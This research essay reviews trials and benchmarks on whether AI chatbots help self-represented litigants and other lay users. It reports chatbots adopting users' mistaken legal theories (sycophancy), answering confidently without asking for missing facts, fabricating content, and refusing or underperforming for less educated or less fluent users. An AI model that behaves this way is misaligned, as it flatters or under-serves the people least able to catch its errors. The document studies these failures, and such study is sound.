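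Overload affects people who do open the letter and look for help. A guide of 60 to 100 pages has to cover every situation a reader might be in, and the reader has to work out which pages apply while also dealing with work, children and the money problem that may have started the case. A chatbot can do much better by asking a few questions and leaving out everything irrelevant. But it may also leave out something relevant, and a user who hasn't seen the full guide has no way to know.

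Other people understand the law and still do not know what to do next. "Serve the defendant" is a correct instruction, but a beginner cannot act on it. They need to be told something like "Take two copies to the sheriff's office on this street before four o'clock on Friday, and bring the fee." Advice this specific is more useful than a general explanation, but it also contains more details that could be wrong. Wrong opening hours would mean a wasted trip, and the person could lose the case if the date is wrong.

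Greiner and colleagues propose a redesign that borrows from psychology, public health education, marketing and artificial intelligence, and give examples of reworked legal materials. The comparison with public health is apt because people rarely fail to take a course of tablets for lack of pharmacological knowledge, and doctors have learned to use reminders and simple schedules.

This implies that when a tool supplies only text, better text will help some people a great deal and others hardly at all. A tenant who is willing to act but cannot understand a form needs an explanation, which a chatbot can give. Explanation alone will do little for a tenant who is too frightened to go to court or cannot get time off work for the hearing. That tenant might need a phone call, a companion or a different hearing date.

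### Evidence on legal technology

Well before ChatGPT, courts and charities put some of this help online. The usual tool was a guided interview, a website that asks plain questions and uses the answers to fill in a court form. The overall record of "justice tech", meaning technology for people with legal problems, is disputed. A Georgetown Law commentary, *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, repeats its author's earlier argument that there is "little evidence that justice tech helps people".

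The Philadelphia trial supports that view only weakly. Its online self-help was a long document that people could find only if they knew the address. A guided interview that produced each form in turn, with instructions on where to take it, might have done better. The trial is strong evidence against leaving people with a manual, but it doesn't show whether better software would help.

Bankruptcy offers a more promising example. Upsolve, an American charity founded in 2016, runs a free website that prepares the papers for a simple Chapter 7 bankruptcy, which cancels most unsecured debts such as credit card balances. It reports that its users have shed hundreds of millions of dollars of debt, a real benefit beyond completed forms. The task suits software unusually well because the forms are the same across the country, the facts are mostly lists of debts and possessions, and a simple case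 usually has no opponent arguing back. A court-appointed trustee also reviews every case and questions the debtor, so an expert sees the papers.

Upsolve's figures do not show how much of this Upsolve caused. It screens out people with complicated finances, and those who finish its long questionnaire are likely to be more persistent. Without it, some would have managed with the court's blank forms, and others would have found a lawyer. The same selection problem makes lawyers' win rates misleading. A fair test would offer the tool to a random half of eligible debtors and then compare the court records of both halves.

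Researchers have run trials like this on a much simpler technology. In New York City, Fishbane, Ouss and Shah tested text messages to people who had received a criminal summons to appear in court for a minor offence. The messages reduced missed court dates by 21%, according to results published in *Science* in 2020. A redesigned summons, with the date and place of the hearing moved to the top, reduced missed dates by 13%. People who appear can still lose their case, but missing the date could lead to an arrest warrant, so getting them to court was useful in itself.

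So the claim that there is little evidence is too sweeping if it covers every kind of technology. It is more accurate for tools that explain the law or write documents, because Upsolve has good results but no comparison group, and the New York messages contained no legal advice. Those messages told people where to be and when without being asked, which a chatbot that only answers questions cannot do for someone who has forgotten the hearing.

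## Whether AI helps less skilled people more

In several experiments, the weakest participants' work improved the most when they used AI, which casts doubt on the idea that AI errors do the most harm to the least skilled. If the same were true in court, the litigants who know least about the law would gain the most from a chatbot, even after accounting for the harm from its mistakes.

A small example shows why AI might help less skilled people more. Suppose a chatbot's draft would score 70 out of 100, and everyone who uses it hands in something close to that draft. Someone who would have scored 40 alone gains about 30 points, while someone who would have scored 65 gains about five. Someone who would have scored 85 loses about 15 unless they notice that their own version was better. The weakest person gains the most without needing any skill, provided the chatbot is good at the task and its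 draft is all they need.

### Early experiments with workers and law students

In a 2023 study, Noy and Zhang gave more than 400 professionals, including grant writers and managers, two short writing tasks, such as a press release, and let half use ChatGPT for the second. With ChatGPT, people who had done badly on the first task improved the most, while those who had done well got faster but no better, as Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz explain in *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond found a similar pattern among about 5,000 customer service agents whose software suggested replies. The agents resolved about 15% more issues an hour on average. New and less skilled agents gained the most, and the best agents' quality slipped slightly. The software was trained on past conversations, so its suggestions probably spread the best agents' habits to everyone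 else.

Dell'Acqua and colleagues tested management consultants with and without GPT-4. When the consultants developed ideas for new products, GPT-4 improved the work of the less skilled half by 43% and that of the more skilled half by 17%, according to Choi and colleagues. Dell'Acqua's team also set a problem that they expected the model to get wrong. Consultants with AI were 19 percentage points less likely to solve it correctly than those without.

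*AI Assistance in Legal Analysis* (Choi and Schwarcz, 2023) found that GPT-4 helped law students with simple multiple-choice questions but not with complex essays. Forty-eight students at the University of Minnesota took one exam without AI and another with it. Weaker students' scores rose by 45% and top students' scores fell by 20%, according to Legal Cheek's *High flying law students perform worse in exams when using AI* (2023). Luck may explain part of both changes, because students who score lowest on one exam have often had a bad day and tend to do better on the next, with or without AI, while top scorers tend to do worse.

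Choi and colleagues followed this with a randomised trial in the summer of 2023. Fifty-nine Minnesota students each completed four tasks (a complaint, a contract, a section of an employee handbook and a memo to a client) and used GPT-4 for two of them. The graders did not know who had used it. GPT-4 changed average grades very little, with effects ranging from a loss of 0.07 points to a gain of 0.24 on a four-point scale, but it cut the time taken by 12% to 32%. On the tasks where it helped most, students whose unaided work had the lowest grades gained the most.

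### Newer tools and law students

Later trials confirm that AI can improve legal work, but they are less clear on whether it helps less skilled people more. In *AI-Powered Lawyering*, Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026) tested two newer kinds of tool on 127 students from the Minnesota and Michigan law schools. One was o1-preview, an early reasoning model, which works through a problem in steps before answering. The other was Vincent AI, a legal research product that retrieves relevant legal sources and bases its answer on them. Each student did two tasks without AI and two with each tool (Michigan Law, 2025).

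Both tools improved the overall quality of the work on four of the six tasks, by 10% to 28% with o1-preview and by 8% to 15% with Vincent AI, according to LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025). Both also saved time on five of the six. Much of the improvement in quality was in clarity, organisation and professionalism, although o1-preview also deepened the legal analysis on three tasks. The evidence on whether either tool made the work more accurate was mixed. Graders found 11 fabrications in the work done with o1-preview and three in the work done with Vincent AI.

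Grades are an imperfect guide to what would happen in court. A grader might take a few marks off a well-organised answer that overlooks a deadline, but a judge might end the case of a litigant who missed it. In the formula for the net value of AI, L is the loss from an unnoticed error, and a classroom exercise does not impose that loss.

The newer tools also seem to have helped stronger students. In an interview for the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, Schwarcz said that GPT-4 had helped weaker students and hurt others, but o1-preview and Vincent AI had helped everyone, including high performers. The same would happen in the example at the start of this section if the chatbot's draft scored 90 instead of 70. Everyone would gain, though the weakest would still gain the most if everyone handed in that draft.

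The most recent of these trials, reported in *Artificial Intelligence and Human Legal Reasoning* (Bednar, Cleveland, Erbsen and Schwarcz, April 2026), used Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google's leading model when the trial took place in autumn 2025. About 100 second- and third-year Minnesota students worked on an unfamiliar area of law, restrictions that bind later owners of personal property. According to Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?*, they had up to 75 minutes to turn five legal sources into a single statement of the rule. Half used Gemini. All the students then answered multiple-choice questions and applied the rule to a client's problem without AI.

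Students with Gemini did the first task 50% to 70% better, according to Minnesota Law's *Research Insights*, and finished it faster. They also did better on the client's problem, after they had lost access to the AI. The researchers had expected them to do worse, because they would have learned less from the sources. Schwarcz believes that Gemini had helped them understand the law. But students could consult their first memo while working on the client's problem, so some of the benefit may have come from having better notes. The multiple-choice questions are a better test of understanding because students answered them without notes, and on those the researchers found no harm from earlier AI use.

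In the last task, everyone had 20 minutes to use Gemini to revise their advice to the client. Weaker memos tended to improve and stronger ones to get worse, though Midwest Frontier AI reports that the students' overall ranking did not change. Schwarcz suspects that tired students under time pressure accepted edits that made precise sentences vaguer, but calls this speculation. Luck could again explain part of this result, since a memo with an unusually high grade is likely to score lower the next time. No group revised without AI, so the trial cannot separate the effect of luck from that of Gemini.

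### The Kenyan entrepreneurs

A trial in Kenya found the opposite of the early experiments. Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024), in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, used Facebook advertisements to recruit 640 owners of small businesses such as farms, food stalls, clothes shops and internet cafés. Half received a business adviser on WhatsApp, built on GPT-4. The others received links to business training guides. Like the Philadelphia divorce manual, the guides did little, and only one owner later mentioned them when describing changes to their business.

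Otis and colleagues spent months adapting the assistant to Kenya. It answered each question with three to five practical suggestions and offered more detail on any of them. According to an appendix, the researchers also warned users that the advice might be wrong and told them to think carefully about what to follow.

Over the next two months or so, the assistant had no detectable effect on average revenue and profit. But *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, the version published in Management Science, reports that the assistant left owners whose businesses had been doing worse than the median before the trial nearly 10% worse off, while the better performers may have gained more than 15%. The evidence for the loss is stronger than for the gain. In the 2024 paper, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.03 to 0.15 standard deviations worse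 for the weaker businesses, and from 0.02 worse to 0.38 better for the stronger ones, a range that includes no effect.

Weaker owners sent the assistant a median of nine messages, compared with about eight for stronger owners, and both groups asked about similar topics and received similar advice. When Otis and colleagues trained a program to predict from an owner's questions whether the business was weak or strong, it did no better than chance. The groups differed in the changes they made afterwards. When describing their recent changes, 41% of weaker owners without the assistant mentioned discounts or advertising, and having the assistant raised this share by about 12 percentage points. There was no such increase among stronger owners, who more often described specific changes, such as finding another source of power during blackouts or renting out gaming accessories in an internet café.

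The researchers conclude that weaker owners were worse at choosing from a mix of good and bad advice. For example, a shop that cuts its prices or pays for advertising makes less money if customers don't buy more. A stronger owner may be better at seeing which suggestion suits the business.

This explanation is less certain than the result because it rests on the owners' short descriptions of what they changed, and the researchers did not assign anyone to follow particular advice. In a February 2024 draft, Otis and colleagues offered a different explanation, that weaker owners asked for help with harder problems. Weaker businesses may also have had less money to spare, so a failed advertisement would have hurt them more. Whichever explanation is right, people with the same tool, similar questions and a warning about errors got very different results.

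Legal problems often call for the same kind of choice. Suppose a Florida tenant asks a chatbot what to do about an eviction claim, and it suggests photographing the broken boiler, writing to the landlord, calling a housing inspector, proposing a payment plan and filing a response with the court. Every suggestion is reasonable, but only the court response must be filed within the state's five-day limit. A tenant who spends that week on photographs and letters may lose the home even though the chatbot said nothing false.

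The entrepreneurs could see the effect of a price cut in their takings and reverse it, whereas a tenant who misses the deadline may not find out until the landlord has won.

### Legal aid and benefits offices

Workplace tests are closer to ordinary legal problems than a law school exercise is, but the users still had training and colleagues. Chien and Kim (2025), in *Generative AI and Legal Aid*, gave 91 people working in legal aid up to two months of access to paid AI tools. Afterwards, 90% said they had become more productive and 75% intended to keep using the tools. Participants mostly used them for lower-risk work, such as summarising documents, writing first drafts and putting legal language into plain English.

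Everyone in this study had access to AI, so there was no comparison group without it. A lawyer's feeling of being more productive also doesn't show that clients got better results. Chien and Kim randomised who received extra support, including office hours and examples from colleagues. Of those who received it, 88% reported a positive effect from the tools, compared with 62% of those with access alone, according to Law360's *Study Sees Promise for Gen AI Tools in Closing Justice Gap*. If trained legal staff benefited from being shown how to use a chatbot, a litigant working alone probably would too.

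Caseworkers who help people obtain public benefits are a closer match to people in court without lawyers, because they are not usually lawyers themselves. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* describes a randomised trial of a chatbot that explains the rules of programmes such as Medicaid, the US health coverage scheme for people on low incomes. The chatbot improved caseworkers' accuracy by 40% on average, and by more in the hardest cases. This is encouraging because the caseworkers had to get the rules right, which takes more than good writing. But they answer questions about these programmes for a living and can recognise a client's situation in a policy manual. A client using the same chatbot would lack that experience and may be dealing with the programme for the first time.

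### Who the weaker performers were

Most of the people the experiments classed as weaker were weak only by comparison with their colleagues or classmates.

| Study | Participants | Who counted as weaker |
|---|---|---|
| Noy and Zhang | College-educated professionals | People with lower scores on a first writing task |
| Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond | Customer service agents | Newer agents and those who had resolved fewer issues |
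| Choi and colleagues | Law students | Students with lower grades on work done without AI |
| Bednar and colleagues | Second- and third-year law students | Students whose memos were weaker before revision |
| Otis and colleagues | Kenyan business owners | Owners with below-median revenue and profit |

In the 2023 trial at Minnesota's law school, then ranked sixteenth in the United States, GPT-4 helped students near the bottom of the group more than it helped the best ones. But even those weaker students knew what a complaint was for and could tell a court's decision from a lawyer's argument. The gains may not keep growing as skill falls further, because at some point a person may no longer know enough to use GPT-4's answers.

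The Kenyan owners show that general education does not determine who benefits from AI either. Just over half had finished college, and only about one in ten had never started it, according to the appendix by Otis and colleagues. The weaker owners seem to have lacked judgment about their own businesses. This fits the unemployment trial by Greiner and Pattanayak, in which education only weakly predicted who would cope without a lawyer.

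Schwarcz, whose trials provide much of the evidence that AI helps weaker students, does not expect the least skilled to benefit most in general. He told the American Arbitration Association that AI works best when users can judge the quality of its output, and predicted that senior lawyers would benefit more than junior ones. He bans his own first-year students from using it because he thinks they need to develop legal skills before they can use AI well. He has no trial results to support either view, but his caution is a reason not to read the findings as a recommendation for people with no legal training.

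### When litigants could see the same gains

The law students started with much of the work already done. In the 2023 trial, Choi and colleagues gave them the elements of each claim, meaning the facts a complaint has to establish, before asking them to draft a complaint. The students also received about two hours of video training, which told them to assess each task themselves before using GPT-4. A litigant without a lawyer might not know which claim to bring or what its elements are.

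A court can supply some of this. If a debt form lists the possible defences and explains the age limit on debts, a defendant can ask a chatbot how each defence applies and check whether the draft leaves any out. The chatbot's task is then much closer to those in the trials. A defendant who types "I got sued for an old credit card, what do I do?" is more like the Kenyan owners, with several suggestions to choose from and little idea which matters most.

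Models can already answer a clear legal question very well. Salinas et al. (2026) found that law professors in blind comparisons preferred Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers to their colleagues' about 76% of the time. Newer models are better still, and users have less to filter out when a tool rarely gives bad advice. But lay users may not get answers of the same quality. In a medical trial by Bean and colleagues, members of the public using a chatbot did no better than those using their usual sources, although the models did well on their own.

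Checking was also easier for the students than it would be for most litigants. In the Gemini trial, the researchers told the students to compare the AI's summary with the five sources, which contained all the law they needed. A litigant would first have to find the right sources and could not be sure of having found them all. Giving litigants the relevant statute and court guide alongside the chatbot's answer would help, if they had the time and confidence to read them.

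Choi and colleagues report that the students in the 2023 trial also correctly identified, before seeing their grades, the tasks on which GPT-4 had helped most. Someone who can tell where AI is useful can use a chatbot to write a letter and look elsewhere for a deadline, but a litigant with no legal experience has little basis for making that distinction.

The effect of AI assistance also depends on whether anyone catches a mistake before it does harm. Legal aid lawyers can correct a draft before it reaches the court, and a bankruptcy trustee may catch an error afterwards. A tenant facing the landlord's lawyer alone may have no such protection. David Holtz, a co-author of the Kenyan study, told Columbia Business School there is "some evidence" that human coaches may be able to supply the expertise that AI users lack. For litigants, a short conversation with a court navigator or legal aid worker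 about which suggestion to act on first might provide that expertise at far lower cost than full representation.

Some litigants, such as defendants who would otherwise lose by default, could gain even without these protections because they have so little to lose. The weaker Kenyan owners, by contrast, had working businesses that bad advice could damage. Their result is more worrying for litigants who give up a reasonable plan, such as accepting a fair settlement or using the clerk's standard form, to follow a chatbot's advice.

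None of these trials gave a legal task to people without legal training or supervision. Researchers could test whether the gains carry over by giving members of the public a realistic debt claim and randomly assigning them the court's form alone, a chatbot alone, or both. Lawyers would check whether each person had responded in time and raised the right defences. Researchers would need to measure people's skill on a different case beforehand, so that improvement after an unlucky first attempt was not mistaken for a gain from AI. They should also leave people free to ignore the claim or act on only part of the advice, since the Kenyan trial suggests that much of the difference between stronger and weaker users arises after the chatbot has answered.

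## Why people without legal training get worse answers

Some of the difference between stronger and weaker users arises before the chatbot answers, because a litigant without a lawyer has to choose which facts to include and write the question alone. The error rate, e, in the formula for the net value of AI can therefore be higher for a layperson than for a lawyer using the same model on the same case.

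### One debt, two descriptions

Suppose a collector sues over a credit card debt five years after the defendant's last payment, in a state where creditors have four years to sue. A lawyer would give a chatbot the date of the last payment, the date the collector filed and the state, and ask which defences to raise. A capable model should point out that the claim is probably too late.

The defendant may describe the same case very differently. They might leave out the last payment because they do not know it matters, and without its date no model can work out whether the claim is late. Or they might mention it halfway through a long account of a divorce, a lost job and rude phone calls. Lou and Shin cite experiments by Liu and colleagues (2024) in which models used information best when it was at the beginning or end of a long prompt and did much worse when it was in the middle.

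The defendant may also misunderstand the law and believe, for example, that they owe nothing because the original lender has sold the debt. A debt buyer can usually sue, though it has to prove that it owns the debt. A chatbot that accepts the defendant's mistake may write a polished response based on an argument that will fail.

The defendant may also ask the wrong question. Someone who assumes the case is lost may ask only how to propose a payment plan. The chatbot can answer that correctly, but the defendant then pays a debt that the court would not have enforced. In some states, a payment can also restart the time limit for suing over the debt.

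A lawyer would ask this client when they last paid. A chatbot could ask too, but if it guesses or accepts the client's theory, the information the client left out leads to an error in its answer.

### What laypeople leave out

In *LexPilot*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) report a small pilot with 16 undergraduates, eight studying law and eight with no legal background. Each student worked through 50 real Chinese civil cases, reading the facts of each for two minutes and then writing to a legal assistant from memory as if they were the person suing. Legal experts had picked out two details in each case that decided the outcome. The law students included 86.6% of these details and the laypeople 68.1%, although the lay messages were nearly as long. One in five lay messages contained neither detail, compared with 6% of the law students' messages.

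These percentages come from 800 messages by only 16 writers, so two or three unusually careful or careless people could have changed them a lot. The participants were also recalling a stranger's dispute. Real litigants know their own facts far better, but they have lived through many events that feel important but are irrelevant to the case.

An earlier experiment in New Zealand had a similar result. For *Tighten, Cull and Focus* (Toy-Cronin et al., 2022), laypeople and lawyers explained the same problem in a mock online court portal. Retired judges then assessed some of the claims without knowing who had written them. The lay claims were worse overall. Laypeople were worse at reporting the legally important details, and they sometimes confused the reader by including one without making its purpose clear. But legal training was only a rough guide to who would describe the case well, since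 some laypeople wrote very good claims and some lawyers wrote poor ones, including claims so complex that they would have cost too much to pursue.

Real questions to a chatbot can contain much less detail than the messages in these experiments. *LLMs & Legal Aid* (Kuk and Harasta, 2025) analysed 3,847 questions that 1,252 people sent in 2023 to a GPT-4 tool run by Frank Bold, a Czech legal group. About 70% contained no facts about the person's situation. Half were 117 characters or shorter, and a few were a single word, such as "rent" or "divorce".

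Many of these people wanted general information, which does not require personal facts. But 35% of the questions sought advice on what to do and only 30% included any facts, so some people must have asked for advice without describing their case. These figures are approximate because GPT-4o sorted the questions and nobody checked the results. Some of those who did include facts gave far more than a lawyer would have needed. Kuk and Harasta suspect that these people were afraid of leaving out something essential.

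### How models handle an incomplete story

Zhang, Li and colleagues gave the incomplete messages from their pilot to GPT-5.4, GLM-5 and Kimi-K2.5. Only 4% to 7% of the models' answers mentioned that the information was insufficient. Another 34% to 41% went straight to predicting the outcome, and 20% to 32% gave general advice without discussing how the missing facts might change it. The rest were more useful because they explained what would follow under different versions of the facts.

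In one message, a farmer described taking a neighbour's sheep in retaliation after it ate the farmer's crops. The police mediated, and the farmer signed a document that seemed to settle the matter. Days later the neighbour took 500 bundles of the farmer's cornstalks, and the farmer asked whether to sue for their value. Kimi-K2.5 replied that the farmer "absolutely" could and listed the papers to take to court. The reply included no question about what the document said, although the farmer might have agreed in it to give up the cornstalks.

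A model can also collect the facts and still go wrong by adopting the user's view of the law. Researchers call this sycophancy. *DLawBench* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested for it in consultations based on 461 Chinese and American court cases. One model played a client who knew only their own side of the story. Another played the lawyer, and had up to ten exchanges with the client before writing a legal memo. Other models graded the memo against what the court had found, and legal experts agreed with 95.5% of the grading decisions they checked. The best of the 26 models tested as lawyers, GPT-5.5, scored only 0.562 out of 1 for legal reasoning.

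In a memo on a performance pay dispute, Claude Opus 4.6 covered 95% of the relevant facts and made no unsupported claims, yet scored zero on the legal issues. The client thought the employer had underpaid wages, and the model built its analysis on that theory without first establishing whether the client was entitled to the bonus. A layperson would struggle to see what was wrong with such a memo, because the facts are right and the analysis matches what they already believe.

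The models did worse with clients who deferred to them or gave short, reluctant answers. Clients who challenged the models got results much closer to those of cooperative clients. A tenant who is ashamed of falling behind on the rent, or who assumes the chatbot knows best, may therefore get a worse answer than one who argues with it.

Lawyers who read chatbot conversations also noticed that the chatbots did not ask enough questions. Escher, Elliott and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice*, turned 65 court decisions about unlicensed legal advice into test conversations and ran them on 23 models. Four lawyers each reviewed ten transcripts in their own field. They were less concerned about invented cases, usually legal professionals' main worry, than about chatbots that invited users to rely on them without asking for essential facts. In immigration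 cases, the chatbots learned too little about people's situations and goals, then gave muddled advice, including steps that could draw the attention of officials trying to deport the user. Forty transcripts are too few to show how often these problems occur.

*PLawBench* (2026), another test of legal consultation, describes related weaknesses in 183 low-scoring answers. Models had trouble linking events to their legal consequences and often did not ask for the evidence needed to support a key fact. A litigant who tells the truth but cannot prove it may still lose, so a chatbot that never asks about evidence can leave them too confident.

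### Typos and irrelevant detail

In their own experiment, Lou and Shin tested how three small OpenAI models handle untidy writing. They gave the models 100 multiple-choice questions from LEXam, a collection of law school exam questions, in clean and degraded forms. One degraded form had a typo in every second, third or fourth word. Another placed the question between two blocks of text about beautiful scenery, each 10 or 30 sentences long. The third put two sentences about scenery between each sentence of the question and the next.

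GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-4o-mini generally became less accurate when questions contained typos or added background details, but by different amounts, and both changes altered the models' ranking. The same change sometimes made one model more accurate and another less accurate. Extra typos did not always lower a model's score further. GPT-4.1-nano began several answers by pointing out a likely typo, so noticing a typo was not enough to prevent errors. The changes in ranking matter to anyone choosing a model for the public, because the most accurate model on clean questions may not be the most accurate on messy ones.

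The experiment cannot show how much accuracy real litigants lose. With only 100 questions, a difference of a few points could be chance, and few people misspell every second word. Larger models may also cope better. But the degraded questions still contained every fact the model needed, and the right answer was always among the four options. A question that leaves out the date of the last payment is harder to answer than one that misspells it. Lou and Shin call the experiment a primer, and expect irrelevant facts that resemble relevant ones to do more harm than background description.

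### A medical trial with 1,298 people

The best evidence on what happens when untrained people consult a chatbot comes from medicine. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 1,298 adults in the UK. Participants read a description of someone falling ill at home and imagined it was happening to them. They chose one of five levels of care, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice.

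Three doctors had written ten such scenarios and agreed on the right level of care for each. Four other doctors had listed the relevant conditions. Bean and colleagues randomly assigned participants to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group, whose members could use whatever they normally would at home. Most people in the control group used a search engine or went straight to a website they trusted, usually the National Health Service site. Each of the four groups gave 600 responses.

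The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models, with no person involved.

| Model | Named a relevant condition when working alone | Mentioned one in conversation with a participant | Chose the right level of care when working alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

Participants who used these models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%. The control group did about as well at choosing care, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users.

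The models' answers included a relevant medical condition far less often in conversations with people than when the models were given the whole scenario, partly because people left out some of what they had read. Bean and colleagues examined 30 conversations closely. In 16, the participant's first message gave only part of the necessary information. In seven of those, the participant added more symptoms later, sometimes in reply to a question from the model.

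The models also made mistakes. Two participants described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, while the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

The second breakdown came after the model answered. In at least 30% of cases, participants left a relevant condition out of their final answer even though it had come up in the conversation. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Participants named an average of 1.3, of which 39% were correct, so they picked out the correct suggestions only slightly better than chance. The weaker Kenyan entrepreneurs seem to have had the same difficulty with business advice.

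In the formula, the first breakdown raises the error rate, e, and the second suggests a low chance of noticing an error, d. Some participants steered the conversation away from a mistake. One held back information and used it to test the model's suggestions, a check that a litigant could copy. But others relied on poor signals, such as how confident the chatbot seemed.

Bean and colleagues collected their data on the three models between August and October 2024. Current models are much stronger and may be better at drawing out missing facts. The researchers expect newer models to score higher on medical tests but are unsure whether real users will benefit. The participants were also not ill, and people with real symptoms might describe them more fully, or panic and describe them worse.

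Legal problems could well be harder than medical ones. Most people in Britain have some idea of when to see a family doctor and when to go to hospital, but few know what a motion to dismiss is.

The trial also gives reason for caution about DLawBench and LexPilot, which use models to play the clients. When Bean and colleagues replaced their participants with simulated patients, the share naming a relevant condition rose to 60.7%. Simulated patients and real people also had difficulty with different scenarios. Tests with simulated clients can show that a model fails to ask an important question, but they are poor predictors of how often real people will be misled.

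### Whether models answer some people worse

A model might also give a layperson a worse answer because of who they appear to be, apart from what they write about the case. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) tested this by attaching short biographies to multiple-choice questions on science and common misconceptions, changing only the description of the person asking.

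The problem varied a great deal between models. Claude Opus, a model from early 2024, answered 95.6% of the science questions correctly when it was given no biography of the user. It scored 94.8% when the biography described a highly educated Iranian and 69.3% when it described a less educated one. GPT-4's score barely changed in this comparison, though it did slightly worse for less educated users in some of the other tests.

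Some of the lost accuracy came from refusals. Across both sets of questions, Claude Opus refused to answer about 11% of the time for less educated users with poor English, compared with 3.6% when it was given no user biography. A refusal is usually less dangerous than a wrong answer, but it still leaves these users with less help than others would get.

The biographies were caricatures, such as one of a man from a small Russian village who wrote in broken English about fishing and his old car. Few litigants introduce themselves to a chatbot like this, though chatbots that remember earlier conversations may know a good deal about them. The models tested are also several generations old, so the size of these effects in 2024 is a poor guide to their size now.

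More recent evidence comes from varying how users write, without giving the model a biography of them. Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, produced about 191,000 versions of real requests for help with writing, varying how fluent the English was, and tested 34 models with freely downloadable weights. The models did not copy misspellings into their answers, but they mirrored the vocabulary and broader qualities of the user's writing. The least fluent requests received substantially worse answers than the most fluent.

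This could affect court papers. A tenant who learned English as an adult might ask a chatbot to turn a loosely organised account into a statement for the judge. The statement would have perfect spelling but might still be loosely organised, and the tenant would find that hard to notice.

### Measured error rates

Older studies, of systems that are now out of date, reported high error rates. According to Lou and Shin, Dahl and colleagues (2024) asked chatbots about US federal court cases and found that GPT-4 gave false information 58% of the time and Llama 2 did so 88% of the time. Magesh and colleagues (2025) tested research tools that LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters sold to lawyers in 2024. These tools looked up real legal sources before answering but still gave false or unsupported information in 17% to 33% of their answers.

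Accuracy varies widely between tools and between questions. In early 2026, John, Singh and Panachakel tested three consumer products, ChatGPT, Perplexity and Meta AI, on 60 scenarios in Indian contract law (*Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, 2026). On basic questions about forming contracts, they were right 80% to 100% of the time. On ten scenarios involving a 2018 change in the law and related decisions, ChatGPT was right in 70%, Perplexity in 60% and Meta AI in 50%. John and colleagues suspect that the many older judgments in the training data outweighed the newer statute.

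They also counted the wrong answers that each product had rated at least nine out of ten for confidence. ChatGPT, running GPT-5.2, gave four of these in 60 scenarios (6.7%), Perplexity gave nine (15%) and Meta AI gave 19 (31.7%). The researchers had told each product to answer as a senior judge and reach a definite verdict, which may have raised its confidence scores. But the scenarios were clear and complete, so a layperson's description of the same dispute could well produce more errors.

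None of these figures is a general error rate for legal AI, because each study used different questions and counted different mistakes. The most useful recent figures for litigants may be those for omissions. In the DLawBench consultations, GPT-5.5's memos met only 54% of the experts' criteria for dealing with the legal issues, although what the client had said almost always supported the memos' statements.

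### Free and paid models

People who cannot afford a lawyer may also be unwilling to pay for a chatbot, so it matters whether free products make more mistakes. In the Indian test, John and colleagues used Perplexity's free version and reached Meta AI through WhatsApp, where it is free. Both did worse than ChatGPT. But the three products work in different ways, so the test does not isolate the effect of paying.

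Escher and colleagues included both the default free model and the top paid model from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in their audit. Their automatic grading recorded whether each model gave legal advice and whether it referred the user to a lawyer or other legal resource, but not whether the advice was right.

Comparing larger and smaller models from one company gives a better indication, because companies often put cheaper models in their free products. In DLawBench, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.472 for legal reasoning, while the much cheaper Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.307. Flash-Lite also met 23% of the experts' criteria for follow-up questions, compared with 40% for Pro. If a free product runs a model like Flash-Lite, the people with the least money may get the tool least able to ask about facts they left out.

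### Whether better models widen the gap

Lou and Shin argue that progress in AI could widen the gap between the answers lawyers get and the answers laypeople get. Developers compete on benchmarks made of clear, complete legal questions, so models may improve most for people who can write such questions. Lou and Shin also cite a 2025 study by Kirichenko and colleagues, in which extra training in reasoning made models 24% worse, on average, at declining to answer questions that had no answer. If the same holds for legal questions, a model could become better at law and also more likely to guess when a user leaves something out.

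The main LexPilot experiment allows a partial test of this argument. Zhang, Li and colleagues wrote two versions of a consultation for each of 432 Chinese court cases, one complete and one without the decisive facts, and asked models to predict the court's decision. On their scale, 1 means perfect agreement with the court and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

| Model | Complete facts | Decisive facts missing | Gap |
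|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.646 | 0.431 | 0.215 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.623 | 0.428 | 0.195 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.592 | 0.357 | 0.235 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.553 | 0.382 | 0.171 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 0.518 | 0.381 | 0.137 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.504 | 0.350 | 0.154 |
| Kimi-K3 | 0.484 | 0.321 | 0.163 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 0.469 | 0.348 | 0.121 |

The three models that did best with complete facts also had the scores that fell the most when facts were missing, as Lou and Shin would predict. In these cases, even the weakest of the eight models scored higher with a complete description than the strongest did with facts missing (0.431). Letting the models ask up to three rounds of questions recovered only about a quarter of the loss on average.

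But Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol also had the highest scores when facts were missing. A layperson who switched to either of them from a weaker model would probably get better answers, even though a lawyer would gain more from the same switch. Gemini 3.8 Flash is the exception, because it beat GLM-5.3 and MiniMax-M3 on complete cases but did worse than both on incomplete ones. The gap also looks smaller as a proportion of each model's score. When facts were missing, the top two models' scores fell by about a third, much the same as for GLM-5.3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K3.

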